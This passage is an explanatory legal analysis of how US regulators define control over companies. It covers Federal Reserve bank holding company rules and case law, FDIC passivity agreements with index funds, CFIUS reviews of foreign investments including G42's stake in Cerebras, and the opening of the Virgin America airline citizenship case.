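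The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that last argument. In *Patagonia Corporation v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, Judge Ely (1975) held that Congress had defined "subsidiary" for the whole act and that Patagonia could ask for a finding. He noted that the Federal Reserve had considered a similar request from one company and refused to consider another's. He also held that Patagonia was entitled to a trial-type hearing, with witnesses and cross-examination, because the two sides disputed specific facts about Patagonia and Pima. The court sent the case back without deciding whether Patagonia had the influence it claimed.

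Patagonia apparently failed to prove that it had a controlling influence in 1968, judging by the title of a Federal Reserve press release, *Determination made that Patagonia Corporation is not indefinitely grandfathered* (1977). Yet the Federal Reserve still cites its 1977 decision for a broad standard, taken from *Detroit Edison*, under which an influence can be controlling even if the holder does not always get its way. The 2020 rule would not settle the case automatically, because a holder with 20.005 percent of the votes and a fifth of the directors meets none of the conditions for presuming control unless it has some other relationship with the target.

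The procedure still includes the hearing that Patagonia won, for a holder that contests important facts. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the Federal Reserve sole discretion over whether to begin a case with a preliminary determination. Some commenters wanted holders to have more than 30 days to respond to one. The Federal Reserve replied that 30 days was at least as long as in its similar procedures, and that a firm could ask for more. Judge Ely had left open whether the agency could write rules that reduced the need for formal hearings. The 2020 presumptions apply during the hearing and don't replace it.

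### Interamericas and the "potential for manipulation"

The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, dealt with a much more secretive investor in *Interamericas Investments v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (1997). Judge Barksdale wrote that Peter Ulrich, a Mexican national living in Conroe, Texas, and several associates set out to acquire a US bank. Their lawyer, Robert Rice, told Ulrich that the Federal Reserve would not approve control by foreign investors. In 1985 the group formed Interamericas Investments in the Cayman Islands and promised its Mexican investors anonymity.

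The organisers deposited money at a Houston bank, which used the deposits as security for loans to residents of Conroe. The residents used the loans to become the owners on paper of most of the National Bank of Conroe. They signed their votes over to Rice for ten years, and most of them paid nothing for their shares. Rice then formed a holding company to own the bank. His application to the Federal Reserve left out Interamericas and the plan to issue it 95 percent of the holding company's equity as nonvoting shares.

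The Federal Reserve eventually imposed penalties of $1 million on Interamericas and $10,000 on Ulrich, who had sold their shares at profits of about $6.6 million and $42,000 respectively. They argued in court that they had not had control. By 1988 Ulrich and Rice had fallen out and had agreed to put Rice's voting shares in escrow until the Federal Reserve approved their transfer to Ulrich. The agreement barred both men from voting the shares in the meantime.

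Barksdale was unpersuaded because Rice could act only with Ulrich's approval, Ulrich could waive the condition that regulators approve the transfer, and the two men together could exercise any power that Ulrich lacked alone. Their quarrel did not matter, because the statute's test is whether someone has the power to vote the shares. Good faith was no defence to liability. The court also treated the unapproved control as a continuing violation, so the five-year time limit did not protect an arrangement that began more than five years earlier.

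In explaining the voting test, Barksdale wrote that the act may apply because of "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank". The Federal Reserve quoted those words in 2020 to support a low threshold for controlling influence. This stretches the case, because Barksdale was discussing the power to vote 25 percent of the shares and expressly declined to decide whether Interamericas had a controlling influence. A holder has voting power even if it never votes, but the statute's third test covers a company that "exercises" a controlling influence over a bank. *Detroit Edison* supports the Federal Reserve's position better, since that court was interpreting "controlling influence" and accepted latent power as enough.

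### Objections to the low threshold

Several commenters on the 2019 draft argued that Congress had meant the third test to cover only "actual control". They said low thresholds discouraged investment in banks, and banks' investment in young technology companies, without benefiting the public. Some pointed to looser definitions of control in the regulator's treatment of merchant banking and in the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading and their investments in certain funds.

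The Federal Reserve answered that its practice was consistent with the statute, the legislative history and the case law. The legislative history supports it less than this suggests. One passage it cites, from a 1969 hearing, describes companies below the share threshold that still have the power "to direct or cause the direction of" a bank's management or policies. That sounds closer to actual control than to influence that may fail. But appeals courts had read "controlling influence" broadly in utility law by 1943, and Congress chose the same words for banks in 1970. Congress could have picked a narrower phrase if it had wanted to cover only actual control. The Federal Reserve probably has the better argument, though the objection is reasonable.

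Other commenters said that a larger shareholder should cancel a smaller one's influence. Some wanted an exemption for everyone else when one owner has a majority. Others wanted to extend that exemption to cases where one owner has a large enough plurality, or to let the smaller holder do more business with the target. The Federal Reserve preferred a simpler rule and noted that the act allows several companies to control the same target at once. A 25 percent holder has control by law even if another company owns the other 75 percent.

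Knowing that another shareholder has a larger block is also of little use without knowing how that shareholder behaves. In *Detroit Edison*, the largest shareholder had repeatedly failed to get a board seat, while a slightly smaller one had influence. Still, a majority owner that uses its votes can defeat every proposal from a 12 percent holder, and a rule that ignores this will sometimes presume control where little exists. The 12 percent holder can raise this point when it tries to rebut the presumption.

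### Which business relationships give leverage

Commenters objected most to the limits on business between the holder and the target. One suggested letting a holder with between 5 and 10 percent of the votes do business worth up to half of the target's revenues or expenses. Under that proposal, Calder's 9.9 percent shareholder could sell the bank almost $30 million of services a year without a presumption of control, instead of almost $6 million. Some commenters said the draft wrongly treated influence over a contract as influence over the company. For example, a customer may negotiate the price of a service without having any say in the supplier's other decisions. The Federal Reserve kept its limits despite these objections.

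Commenters did persuade the Federal Reserve to stop counting business that was large only for the holder. Suppose a small software firm, Fenn, owns 6 percent of a bank, Calder. Calder provides 60 percent of Fenn's revenue, but Fenn accounts for only 2 percent of Calder's expenses. The draft rule would have presumed that Fenn controlled Calder, even though Fenn is far more dependent on the relationship and a threat from Fenn to walk away would probably hurt Fenn more. The change doesn't help a bank that invests in a start-up, because the start-up is then the target, and even a modest contract with the bank may be a large part of its revenue.

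Some commenters wanted to drop the target's expenses from the test as well. According to the Federal Reserve, they argued that a large expense generally gives the company that pays it no extra control over the company that receives the money. But when the target pays, the relevant question is whether the supplier has power over the target. The commenters conceded an exception for relationships that are hard to replace.

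The Federal Reserve therefore kept expenses in the test. Its reservation for smaller relationships with "special qualitative significance" preserved an older principle that a noncontrolling investor's business with the target should be both limited in size and unimportant in kind. An accounting percentage measures only size. But the Federal Reserve refused a commenter's request to exclude non-exclusive services available from other providers, because exclusions would complicate the rule. A holder above the limit can thus be presumed to have control even if the target could easily replace it, and would have to use that fact in rebuttal.

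A few commenters proposed abandoning the percentages and presuming control only when a holder threatens to end or change its business with the target in order to influence it. The Federal Reserve agreed that threats may be relevant but said another presumption would make the rule more complex. A stronger reason to reject a test based only on threats is that a company that depends on its shareholder's business may give way without being threatened. Regulators would also need evidence of private conversations, whereas they can find revenues and expenses in the accounts.

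### Why it is harder to give up control than to avoid it

Suppose two investors each own 16 percent of a bank's votes and have no other relationship with it. One bought its shares last month and raises no presumption of control. The other owned 30 percent until last year, so under the two-year rule the Federal Reserve presumes that it still has control.

The reasoning is that a former controller may have chosen the managers, set the policies and built up habits of consultation, and these survive the sale of shares. A new investor with the same stake has none of that. Until 1996, the act similarly presumed that a seller still controlled shares it had transferred if the buyer owed it money or shared certain directors or officers with it, since such a buyer might still answer to the seller. The Federal Reserve keeps its policy statement on that repealed provision because it reflects the same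 principle.

Some commenters wanted a limit higher than 15 percent for retained stakes, or no special presumption. The Federal Reserve kept the limit, along with the exception for targets that now have an unaffiliated majority owner. In the rest of the rule, a larger shareholder does not cancel the presumption of control. The exception may exist because a new majority owner can replace the people and policies that the seller left behind.

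### Index funds and the Change in Bank Control Act

The most public recent dispute over control of US banks concerns fund managers that own large stakes in hundreds of companies and describe themselves as passive. It arises under the Change in Bank Control Act, a separate statute from the one behind the 2020 rule. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises state-chartered banks that are not members of the Federal Reserve System. Anyone acquiring control of a bank that the FDIC supervises must give at least 60 days' notice, during which the FDIC can object, according to its agreement with the fund manager Vanguard (FDIC, 2019).

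Regulations under this act presume control at 10 percent of a class of voting securities. A fund manager with 12 percent of a bank and no other relationship with it is presumed to control it under these regulations, but not under the 2020 rule. Some commenters asked the Federal Reserve to use the new standards for both statutes. It declined because the statutes address different concerns, but said it might later consider matching changes to these regulations and others, including Regulation O, which covers loans to bank insiders. The Federal Reserve (2026) has since proposed to modernise Regulation O, and extended the comment period to 4 November 2026.

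Index funds hold the shares in a market index, so their stakes in banks grow as people invest more in the funds. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Vanguard held stakes of about 10 percent in hundreds of US banks. Vanguard and its rival BlackRock relied on passivity agreements. Under these agreements, a fund manager promises not to try to influence a bank's management or policies, and the regulator lets it hold larger stakes without treating it as a controller.

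Jonathan McKernan, a Republican on the FDIC's board, doubted that these promises were enough. American Banker's *FDIC, Vanguard reach agreement over large stakes in U.S. banks* quotes him as saying that "a growing body of evidence" suggested the three largest managers, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, were not always passive. A resolution he proposed in April 2024 would have required the agency to determine each year whether such managers controlled any of its banks (FDIC, 2024). Banking Dive reports that Rohit Chopra, a Democrat on the board, also wanted tougher terms.

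In July 2024 the FDIC proposed a rule requiring advance notice for large share purchases, including those made through a bank's holding company, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *FDIC Voices Concern over Bank Holdings of Large, Passive Fund Managers* (2025). The FDIC's existing regulations require no separate notice for a purchase of holding company shares if the Federal Reserve reviews a notice of that purchase. BlackRock objected to the added oversight. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), its head of regulatory affairs said the company already complied fully with a passivity agreement with the Federal Reserve.

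Vanguard signed a new agreement with the FDIC on 27 December 2024. At covered banks where its investors own 10 percent or more, it promised not to seek board seats, replace senior managers, push for higher shareholder payouts or try to change corporate strategy. ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Signs Updated 'Passivity Agreement' to Limit Its Influence on Banks* (2024) adds that Vanguard gave up the right to file shareholder proposals at those banks and accepted monitoring, which the 2019 agreement did not include. The agreement covers FDIC-regulated banks and their holding companies, but not large banks overseen by the Federal Reserve. McKernan called it a step in the right direction. Vanguard suggested that little would change because it was already a passive investor.

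Vanguard can still vote its shares. This leaves a gap, because a manager with 12 percent of the votes can decide a close director election without asking the bank for anything. Michael Hsu, then the acting head of another bank regulator and a member of the FDIC's board, said that the distinctions between voting, stewardship and control "can be blurry". A manager that never voted would be more clearly passive, but the other shareholders, including any that wanted control, would have more power.

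The FDIC offered BlackRock nearly identical terms within an hour of announcing the Vanguard agreement, and set a deadline of 10 January 2025. According to The Wealth Advisor, BlackRock asked for an extension to 31 March, and the FDIC gave it until February. The FDIC withdrew its proposed notice rule in March 2025. As of late 2026, it is unclear whether BlackRock signed or whether the FDIC has changed its agreement with Vanguard.

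## CFIUS: information access, board seats and a say in decisions

Under the Federal Reserve's rule, a 9 percent shareholder can send an observer to a bank's board meetings and give its managers regular advice without raising a presumption of control. If the shareholder is foreign and the company makes sensitive technology, either of these rights can bring the investment before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), however small the stake.

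### How a review works

CFIUS is a committee of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. An executive order created it in 1975. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security.

CFIUS describes its procedure in its annual report for 2025. Investors and companies usually file voluntarily. A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days, which CFIUS can follow with an investigation of up to 45 more. A declaration is a shorter form that CFIUS assesses within 30 days. If CFIUS finds a risk it cannot resolve, it can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide and can block the deal or order the investor to sell.

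Companies file voluntarily because CFIUS normally cannot reopen a deal it has cleared. It can start its own review of a deal nobody filed, even after the deal has closed. Companies must file for some deals, including certain investments in makers of critical technologies and certain purchases of large stakes by investors with substantial foreign government ownership.

The regulations do not define national security. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons*, which introduced the current regulations in 2020, notes a comment about this but makes no change in response. It cites a list of factors in the statute and Congress's view that CFIUS should not consider the national interest more broadly unless there is a link to security.

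The tests for control and for smaller investments determine only which deals CFIUS may review, so a deal can meet them and still be harmless. Before it imposes conditions or refers a deal to the President, CFIUS must assess the threat the investor poses, the vulnerability of the US business and the likely consequences for national security.

### Control without a percentage

The first ground for a review is that a deal could give a foreign person control of a US business. CustomsMobile's *Title 31*, an online copy of the regulations, defines control as the power to determine, direct or decide important matters affecting a company. Direct or indirect power counts, "whether or not exercised", like the "latent power" in *Detroit Edison*. It can come from a majority of the votes, a "dominant minority", board seats, proxies, a special share, contracts, an informal agreement among investors, or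 other means.

The regulations give examples of important matters:

- the sale, lease or mortgage of the company's principal assets
- mergers, reorganisations and dissolution
- the closure, relocation or substantial alteration of factories or research sites
- major spending, new shares or debt, dividends and the operating budget
- new lines of business
- significant contracts
- policies on confidential technical, financial or other proprietary information
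- the appointment or dismissal of senior managers
- the appointment or dismissal of staff with access to sensitive technology or classified information
- changes to the company's founding documents on any of these matters.

CFIUS looks at what the investor could decide or block. Many items on its list also appear among the Federal Reserve's limiting contractual rights. The main difference is that CFIUS's list has no 5 percent threshold or schedule of percentages.

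Six protections for minority shareholders do not give control by themselves. An investor may block the sale or pledge of all or substantially all of the company's assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy. It may block contracts between the company and its majority investors, and guarantees of those investors' debts. It may buy enough new shares to avoid dilution, and block changes to the rights of its own class of stock. It may also block amendments to the founding documents that would affect any of these protections. CFIUS considers other protections case by case.

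These protections mostly stop a majority owner from taking value out of the company at the minority's expense. The Federal Reserve is stricter about some of them. Its examples of limiting rights include a say over the sale of assets, with no exception for a sale of the whole business. A 6 percent investor whose only veto is over a sale of the whole business may therefore meet the Federal Reserve's presumption of control but not have control under CFIUS's rules.

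The regulations work through several cases, and the size of the stake is a poor guide to the answer.

| Foreign investor's share | Other rights or arrangements | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven directors, and only the listed minority protections | No |
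| 20% | An irrevocable promise of passivity that rules out control, and two of the listed protections | No |
| 50%, split equally among five foreign investors | They financed the purchase jointly and vote as a block, while a US investor owns the other half | Yes, as a group |
| 50%, split equally among five foreign investors | No agreement of any kind to act together | No |

Suppose the Orrell Group, the invented industrial investor, is foreign. With 18 percent of Tarn Instruments, two board seats and vetoes over major decisions, it would almost certainly control Tarn under the CFIUS regulations, though not under Delaware's 2025 definition.

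The same definition of control helps determine who counts as foreign. A company is a foreign person if a foreign national, government or company controls it or could control it. A US corporation under foreign control is therefore a US business that also counts as a foreign investor when it buys a stake in another company.

### Covered investments

Until 2018, CFIUS could review only investments that could give a foreign person control of a company. A foreign investor could buy 5 percent of a chip designer and study its technical documents without coming under CFIUS's jurisdiction. Congress changed this in August 2018 with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). According to the Treasury Department, FIRRMA kept the control test and extended CFIUS's jurisdiction to certain investments that give no control, which the regulations, in force since February 2020, call "covered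 investments."

A covered investment is a foreign investor's purchase of equity in a TID (technology, infrastructure and data) US business. The investor must gain at least one of three things: access to certain technical information, a place on the board or the right to nominate someone to it, or involvement in certain decisions. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt, but CFIUS can still review their deals under the control test.

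The technology category covers businesses that design, test, make or develop critical technologies, such as weapons, many export-controlled products, nuclear equipment and dangerous pathogens. The infrastructure category covers businesses that perform listed functions for listed assets, including major pipelines, ports and internet exchange points. The data category covers businesses that hold or collect sensitive personal data on US citizens. Health, financial and location data usually count only if the business has or plans to have such data on more than a million people, or tailors its products to security agencies. Identifiable genetic test results generally count regardless of how many people they cover.

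Whether a supplier is a TID business can depend on fine details. In one of the regulations' examples, which concerns a large oil storage site, firms that run the site's cyber defences or guard its gate are TID businesses. The maker of its fence and the company that sold it off-the-shelf security software are not.

The first trigger is access to "material nonpublic technical information" held by the TID business. For infrastructure, this means unpublished knowledge of an asset's design, location or operation, including its weaknesses. For critical technology, it means unpublished information needed to design, develop, test or make the product. Financial information about a company's performance does not count.

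In one example, a foreign company plans to buy 4 percent of a business that services the control system of an interstate oil pipeline. The deal gives the foreign company the system's unpublished source code, which meets the access trigger. In another, a foreign fund plans to buy 5 percent of a company that is developing a critical technology. The company will tell the fund when it has completed a demonstration prototype but will provide no technical details. That notice doesn't meet the trigger, because it can't be used to build anything.

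The Federal Reserve's rule has no equivalent test for access to information. CFIUS has one because a foreign investor that learns how a pipeline's control system works could cause harm, or help someone else do so, without influencing any decision at the company it invested in.

**Board rights.** The second trigger is membership of the board or an equivalent body, observer rights, or the right to nominate a director. In one example in the regulations, a foreign company makes a noncontrolling investment in a company whose subsidiary makes a critical technology, and gains the right to nominate one director. That right is enough to make this a covered investment, even though the foreign company invested in the parent rather than the subsidiary.

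The size of the board makes no difference, unlike under the Federal Reserve's rule, and an observer alone is enough. An observer cannot vote but hears the discussion, sees the papers, and may be able to sway the directors who vote.

**Involvement in decisions.** The third trigger is any involvement, other than by voting shares, in "substantive decisionmaking" about critical technologies, sensitive personal data or the listed infrastructure. Involvement includes providing input into a final decision, consulting with or advising a decision-maker, holding a veto, sitting on a committee that makes decisions, and advising on who should be an officer. An investor meets the test if it has the right or ability to take part, even if nobody follows its advice.

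Substantive decisions concern significant matters such as prices, contracts, supply, strategy, research budgets, manufacturing locations, security procedures, access to technology and the handling of personal data. Strictly administrative decisions do not count. In one example, a foreign investor plans to take a 4 percent stake in the operator of a container terminal at a strategic seaport. A right to approve the terminal's customers would count as involvement, but a right to decide whether to claim certain terminal-related tax credits on the investor's own return would not, even though the operator would lose the credits.

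CFIUS's rule is closer to the old utility cases, in which regular advice could amount to a controlling influence, than to modern bank regulation. It covers even unsolicited advice, if the investor has a right to give it. This breadth is easier to defend because CFIUS does not have to treat such a right as control. If an investment is covered, CFIUS may review the deal.

The third trigger, a say in decisions, excludes shareholder voting. A foreign investor with 9 percent of a chip designer can therefore vote against the company's directors every year without meeting this trigger, but an investor with 1 percent and a contractual right to comment on the research budget would meet it.

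### No minimum stake

The definition of a covered investment contains no minimum percentage. If a foreign company buys 0.1 percent of Tarn, whose sensors are on an export-control list, and Tarn lets it send an observer to board meetings, the purchase is a covered investment. The lowest of the Federal Reserve's three tiers starts at 5 percent, fifty times that stake.

A covered investment must involve some equity, because the regulations define an investment as the acquisition of an equity interest, including instruments such as warrants that can become equity. A customer that sees Tarn's designs under a supply contract but owns no shares has not made a covered investment, and neither has a consultant who advises Tarn on research. Both might still know more and have more influence than the observer.

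The regulations exempt stakes of 10 percent or less from the control test only if the investor holds them solely for passive investment, so 10 percent is not the safe level that investors sometimes take it to be. According to CustomsMobile, the investor must have no rights that would amount to control, none of the three covered-investment triggers, no purpose other than passive investment, and no conduct inconsistent with that purpose. An investor with the right to appoint even one director does not qualify for the exemption.

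Rights that an investor gains after the initial purchase also count. In one example, a foreign investor buys 10 percent of a TID business without meeting any of the three triggers. The business later enlarges its board and lets the investor appoint a director. CFIUS can review that change even though the investor bought no more shares. Otherwise, an investor could avoid review by buying passive shares first and negotiating for a board seat later.

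Foreign investors in funds have a partial exception. An investment fund typically has a general partner that manages it and limited partners that provide most of the money, some of whom may sit on an advisory committee. Under section 800.307 of the regulations, a foreign limited partner's seat on that committee does not make the fund's stake in a TID business a covered investment if the partner is passive. The general partner must manage the fund exclusively and must not be foreign. Neither the committee nor the foreign partner may control the fund's investment decisions or the general partner's decisions about the companies in the fund. The foreign partner must not be able to choose, dismiss or set the pay of the general partner on its own, and it must not have any of the three triggering rights, including through its committee seat.

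The exception depends on a partner's powers because its share of a fund is weak evidence of who runs the fund. In one of the control examples, two limited partners each have 49 percent of a partnership and the general partner has 2 percent. If the general partner decides everything important, it alone has control. If the limited partners can each veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, all three have control.

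Certificated airlines are exempt from the covered-investment rules altogether. They have a separate and much older test for foreign influence.

### G42 and Cerebras

Cerebras Systems, a California company, designs unusually large chips for AI. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reports that G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, bought a 1 percent stake in Cerebras for $40 million in 2021. G42 was also Cerebras's largest customer, accounting for 83 percent of its revenue in 2023 and 87 percent in the first half of 2024, according to the *Risk Factors* in Cerebras's 2024 prospectus.

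According to NBC Miami, G42 then agreed to buy another $335 million of Cerebras shares by 15 April 2025, and the two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS of a sale of voting shares. Members of Congress had already worried about G42's connections to China. The companies later changed the agreement to cover only nonvoting shares and withdrew their notice, because they thought CFIUS no longer had jurisdiction.

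Cerebras' *Prospectus Summary* from 2024 lists 22,851,296 nonvoting Class N shares reserved for this purchase and an option for G42 to acquire more. Cerebras had roughly 130 million common and preferred shares, excluding employees' options. The purchase would have given G42 about 15 percent of the enlarged total, in addition to its original 1 percent.

Giving up voting rights made it harder to argue that G42 would control Cerebras. It mattered less for the covered-investment test, which doesn't count voting. Cerebras was almost certainly a TID business, since it needed export licences to send some of its systems abroad, and nonvoting shares are still equity. If the agreement gave G42 access to technical information, a board observer seat or a say in chip development, CFIUS could review the investment regardless of share class. The companies' view was right only if the shares came with none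 of these.

The Federal Reserve's limits on business between a holder and its target apply only to banking, but they are a useful comparison. G42's original stake would have been below the lowest tier, so providing 87 percent of the target's revenue would have raised no presumption of control. If G42 had bought voting shares and reached about 16 percent of the votes, that share of revenue would have been more than forty times the 2 percent limit for a holder of that size.

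Each nonvoting Class N share can become one voting share, so whether the Federal Reserve would presume control depends on who could convert them. If G42 could convert them itself, the Federal Reserve would generally count them as voting shares and presume control. If they could gain votes only after G42 sold them to the public, the Federal Reserve would count them only toward total equity, where 16 percent is far below the one-third limit. In that case, the switch to nonvoting shares would have removed the presumption even though Cerebras still depended on G42 for most of its income.

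Business dependence does not trigger CFIUS review. Buying chips is not an investment, so G42's orders alone gave CFIUS nothing to review. The regulations, published on govinfo, do require parties filing a notice to disclose whether the US business is the sole source of a product for certain government agencies. This shows whether the government depends on the target, which could matter a great deal to the risk assessment. However, the regulations set no percentage threshold for deciding whether a foreign customer has too much leverage over the target.

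CFIUS evidently remained involved after the companies withdrew their notice. On 31 March 2025, Cerebras said it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). The law requires CFIUS to keep information from the parties confidential, so outsiders have to rely mostly on the company's account of what the issues were and how they ended.

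Cerebras still did not go public that year. It withdrew its IPO filing in October, days after raising $1.1 billion from a group led by Fidelity. According to SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025), it was unclear whether the two events were connected. Semafor reported that by late December Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor.

G42 was soon a shareholder again. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company gave G42 a warrant in December 2025 for 1,857,516 nonvoting shares at one cent each, and another in April 2026 for 1,655,975 shares at the same price. G42 exercised both in full, and the shares together made up a little under 2 percent of the company before its public offering. Only about 2 million Class N shares existed at the end of March 2026, which suggests that the planned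 purchase of almost 23 million never took place in its original form.

The offering raised $5.55 billion at $185 a share, according to the final prospectus, available from the investment bank Stifel. At that price, the shares G42 had acquired for about $35,000 were worth roughly $650 million. An investor can thus have a large financial interest in a company with no votes and less than 2 percent of the equity, though an interest in the share price is different from the power to direct the company.

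G42's share of Cerebras's revenue also fell, from 85 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025. But Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, provided another 62 percent in 2025. Together they provided 86 percent, so Cerebras depended on the two about as much as it had on G42 alone. A test that counted only G42 would show a large fall in dependence. Whether to add the university's share depends on whether the two act together. Cerebras's accounts treat them as related parties with respect to each other, but that doesn't establish that they act together.

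OpenAI became a third major partner. It agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity in a deal worth more than $20 billion, lent Cerebras $1 billion and received a warrant for up to 33.4 million nonvoting shares. The contract also restricts Cerebras from selling certain products and services to some of OpenAI's named competitors. This seems to give OpenAI more influence over Cerebras's business decisions than any that Cerebras's filings attribute to G42's shares. CFIUS has no role in the deal because OpenAI is a US company.

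### Conditions short of prohibition

CFIUS can often address a risk without stopping the investment. It can clear the deal in return for conditions the parties accept in a contract, called a mitigation agreement, or it can impose conditions by order. The conditions often correspond to the three triggers. An agreement might limit which employees can see certain designs, keep sensitive data in the United States, bar the foreign investor from certain board discussions, or require a government-approved security officer or director. Independent auditors may check compliance.

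Suppose a foreign Orrell wants 9 percent of Tarn, a board seat and regular technical briefings, and CFIUS is worried about one export-controlled sensor. An agreement with CFIUS could let Orrell have the shares and the seat, provided its director leaves the room when the board discusses that sensor and Tarn stores the designs on a separate system. Orrell would still have a say over Tarn's finances and other products. The Federal Reserve's remedies are usually blunter, requiring a bank investor to reduce its stake or its other ties to the bank.

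Such conditions are difficult to enforce because they have to work for years. A director who leaves the room can still talk to an engineer at lunch, and the government may struggle to find out. The regulations (govinfo) allow CFIUS to reopen a cleared deal after a material breach if no other remedy is adequate, but that threat helps only if someone notices the breach.

Open-ended conditions also cost money long after the deal closes. In February 2025, President Trump's America First Investment Policy called for agreements that generally consist of concrete actions with a deadline rather than permanent compliance duties. This approach suits a task such as moving a database to the United States, but it fits less well when the danger is continuing access, since a foreign director will attend board meetings for as long as the investor has the seat.

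### The 2025 figures

CFIUS handled 347 filings on covered transactions in 2025, made up of 207 notices and 140 declarations, 51 of which were mandatory. There were fewer separate deals than filings, because CFIUS may respond to a declaration by requesting a full notice, and companies often withdraw and refile notices. Fourteen of the filings concerned real estate, which has its own regulations.

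CFIUS cleared 92 of the declarations, about two thirds. It requested a full notice for 36 and could not reach a conclusion on 11, and the parties withdrew the remaining one. Of the 207 notices, 114 went on to an investigation. Companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned the other 10 deals, either for commercial reasons or because they and CFIUS could not find acceptable conditions.

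CFIUS cleared 15 notices with a mitigation agreement or order, about 7 percent of the total. It also adopted agreements in two cases that the parties had abandoned. It presumably did so because some risk remained. The Treasury attached conditions to the withdrawal of five other cases. Presidents can act on very few cases, and in 2025 the president decided two for which CFIUS had begun a review that year.

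These totals do not separate minority investments from takeovers. The annual report sorts filings by industry and by the investor's home country, so a 3 percent investment with an observer's seat and the purchase of a whole company can appear on the same line. The mandatory declarations also include both kinds of deal. The figures therefore cannot show how often the three covered-investment triggers bring in a deal that the control test would have missed, or how many of those deals were risky. This is a serious gap because Congress added the triggers to reach such investments.

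### Do the broad triggers deter harmless investment?

Commenters on the draft regulations brought up their effect on foreign investment. The Treasury Department replied that foreign investment was vital to the US economy, and that detailed lists of infrastructure and personal data would make clear which deals were covered. It added that some commenters wanted more precision than general regulations could provide.

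The reply is more convincing for the parts of the rules that a company can easily check, such as whether its pipeline is on the list or whether it has health records on a million people. A company will find it much harder to tell when a friendly investor's phone calls become a right or ability to provide "input into a final decision". A cautious lawyer will advise the investor to file or to stop calling, and a young company may lose useful advice either way.

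The 2025 figures can support both sides. CFIUS cleared most declarations within about 30 days, which suggests that most of these investors posed little risk and usually weren't delayed for long. But a month can matter to a start-up that is running out of money, and the legal deadlines are not always reliable. CFIUS reports that lapses in government funding paused the deadlines on active cases for more than 120 days in total. The figures also leave out investors that chose another country and those that gave up a board seat to avoid filing.

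Investors who file declarations are mostly from friendly countries. In 2025, Japan accounted for 18 declarations, France for 14 and Singapore for 13, against 5 for China. The investors CFIUS worries about most may use full notices, avoid the United States or hide their involvement, so these figures don't prove that the rules catch the wrong people. They do show that investors from friendly countries bear much of the routine filing burden.

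In 2025 the Treasury began a Known Investor Pilot Program to reduce that burden. It collects detailed information from foreign investors before they file a particular deal, so that CFIUS does not have to start by asking who they are. The program is meant to speed up investment from allies and partners, and it will probably help a large fund that makes ten investments a year more than a company making its first. It makes reviews of harmless deals faster, but it does not reduce the number of these deals that qualify for review, because the triggers stay the same.

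Congress had good reason to extend CFIUS review beyond control. If a foreign owner misuses its votes, the President can end its power over the company by ordering it to sell, but the owner will still know any chip design it has seen or any weaknesses in a pipeline's control system. Because the harm from such knowledge can be permanent and does not depend on the size of the stake, it makes sense to review even the smallest stake that comes with access to technical information. The argument is weaker for board observers, because a company can keep them out of technical discussions, and weakest for an investor that gives general advice and sees nothing secret.

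An investor that wants only a financial return can also avoid the covered-investment rules by giving up all three rights that trigger them. The rules therefore mainly burden investors who want to take part in the business. Some of these investors would have been its most useful shareholders, and existing figures do not show how many American companies lost such an investor.

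## Virgin America: deciding who had actual control of an airline

A US airline must be under the "actual control" of US citizens, a standard with no percentage threshold. In 2006 the Department of Transportation, which licenses US airlines, had to apply it to Virgin America, a new airline with mostly American shareholders, a British brand and a lot of British money. The Department first proposed to refuse a licence, but granted one with conditions less than five months later.

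### The citizenship rule

Only a US citizen can hold an airline licence. Under the statute quoted in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2006), a corporation counts as a citizen if it meets all of these conditions:

- it is organised under US federal, state or territorial law
- its president and at least two thirds of its directors and other managing officers are US citizens
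- US citizens own or control at least 75 percent of its voting interest
- US citizens have actual control of it.

The statute sets no limit on nonvoting equity. Travel Weekly's *DOT ruling says Virgin America is a faux American* puts the limit on foreign ownership at 49 percent of the whole company, which seems to reflect the Department's practice. US Airways argued during the case that the limit was only 25 percent for investors from countries with restrictive aviation agreements, which then included Britain.

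To decide who has actual control, the Department considers all the circumstances together and asks whether a foreign person has a "substantial ability to influence" the airline's activities. This test is easier to meet than the term "actual control" suggests, and it is close to how the courts read "controlling influence" in the utility cases.

### An airline that met the limits on paper

The Virgin Group, Richard Branson's British business group, set up Virgin America in January 2004 under the name Best Air. It paid the early costs, wrote a business plan, hired executives, arranged for a fleet of Airbus aircraft and looked for American investors. In November 2005 VAI Partners, a Delaware company financed mainly by hedge funds, took 75 percent of the votes. A Virgin Group company called Carola and two Virgin Group executives kept the other 25 percent.

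VAI chose six of the nine voting directors and the Virgin Group chose three. The chief executive, Frederick Reid, was a US citizen and sat on the board without a vote. Virgin America applied for its licence on 8 December 2005 with exactly the required shares of American votes and American directors. American Airlines, Continental, Delta, US Airways and the pilots' union ALPA opposed the application.

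On 27 December 2006 the Department issued a tentative denial, which gave the parties a chance to object before it made a final decision. It found that the airline exceeded the limit on foreign votes and also failed the test of actual control.

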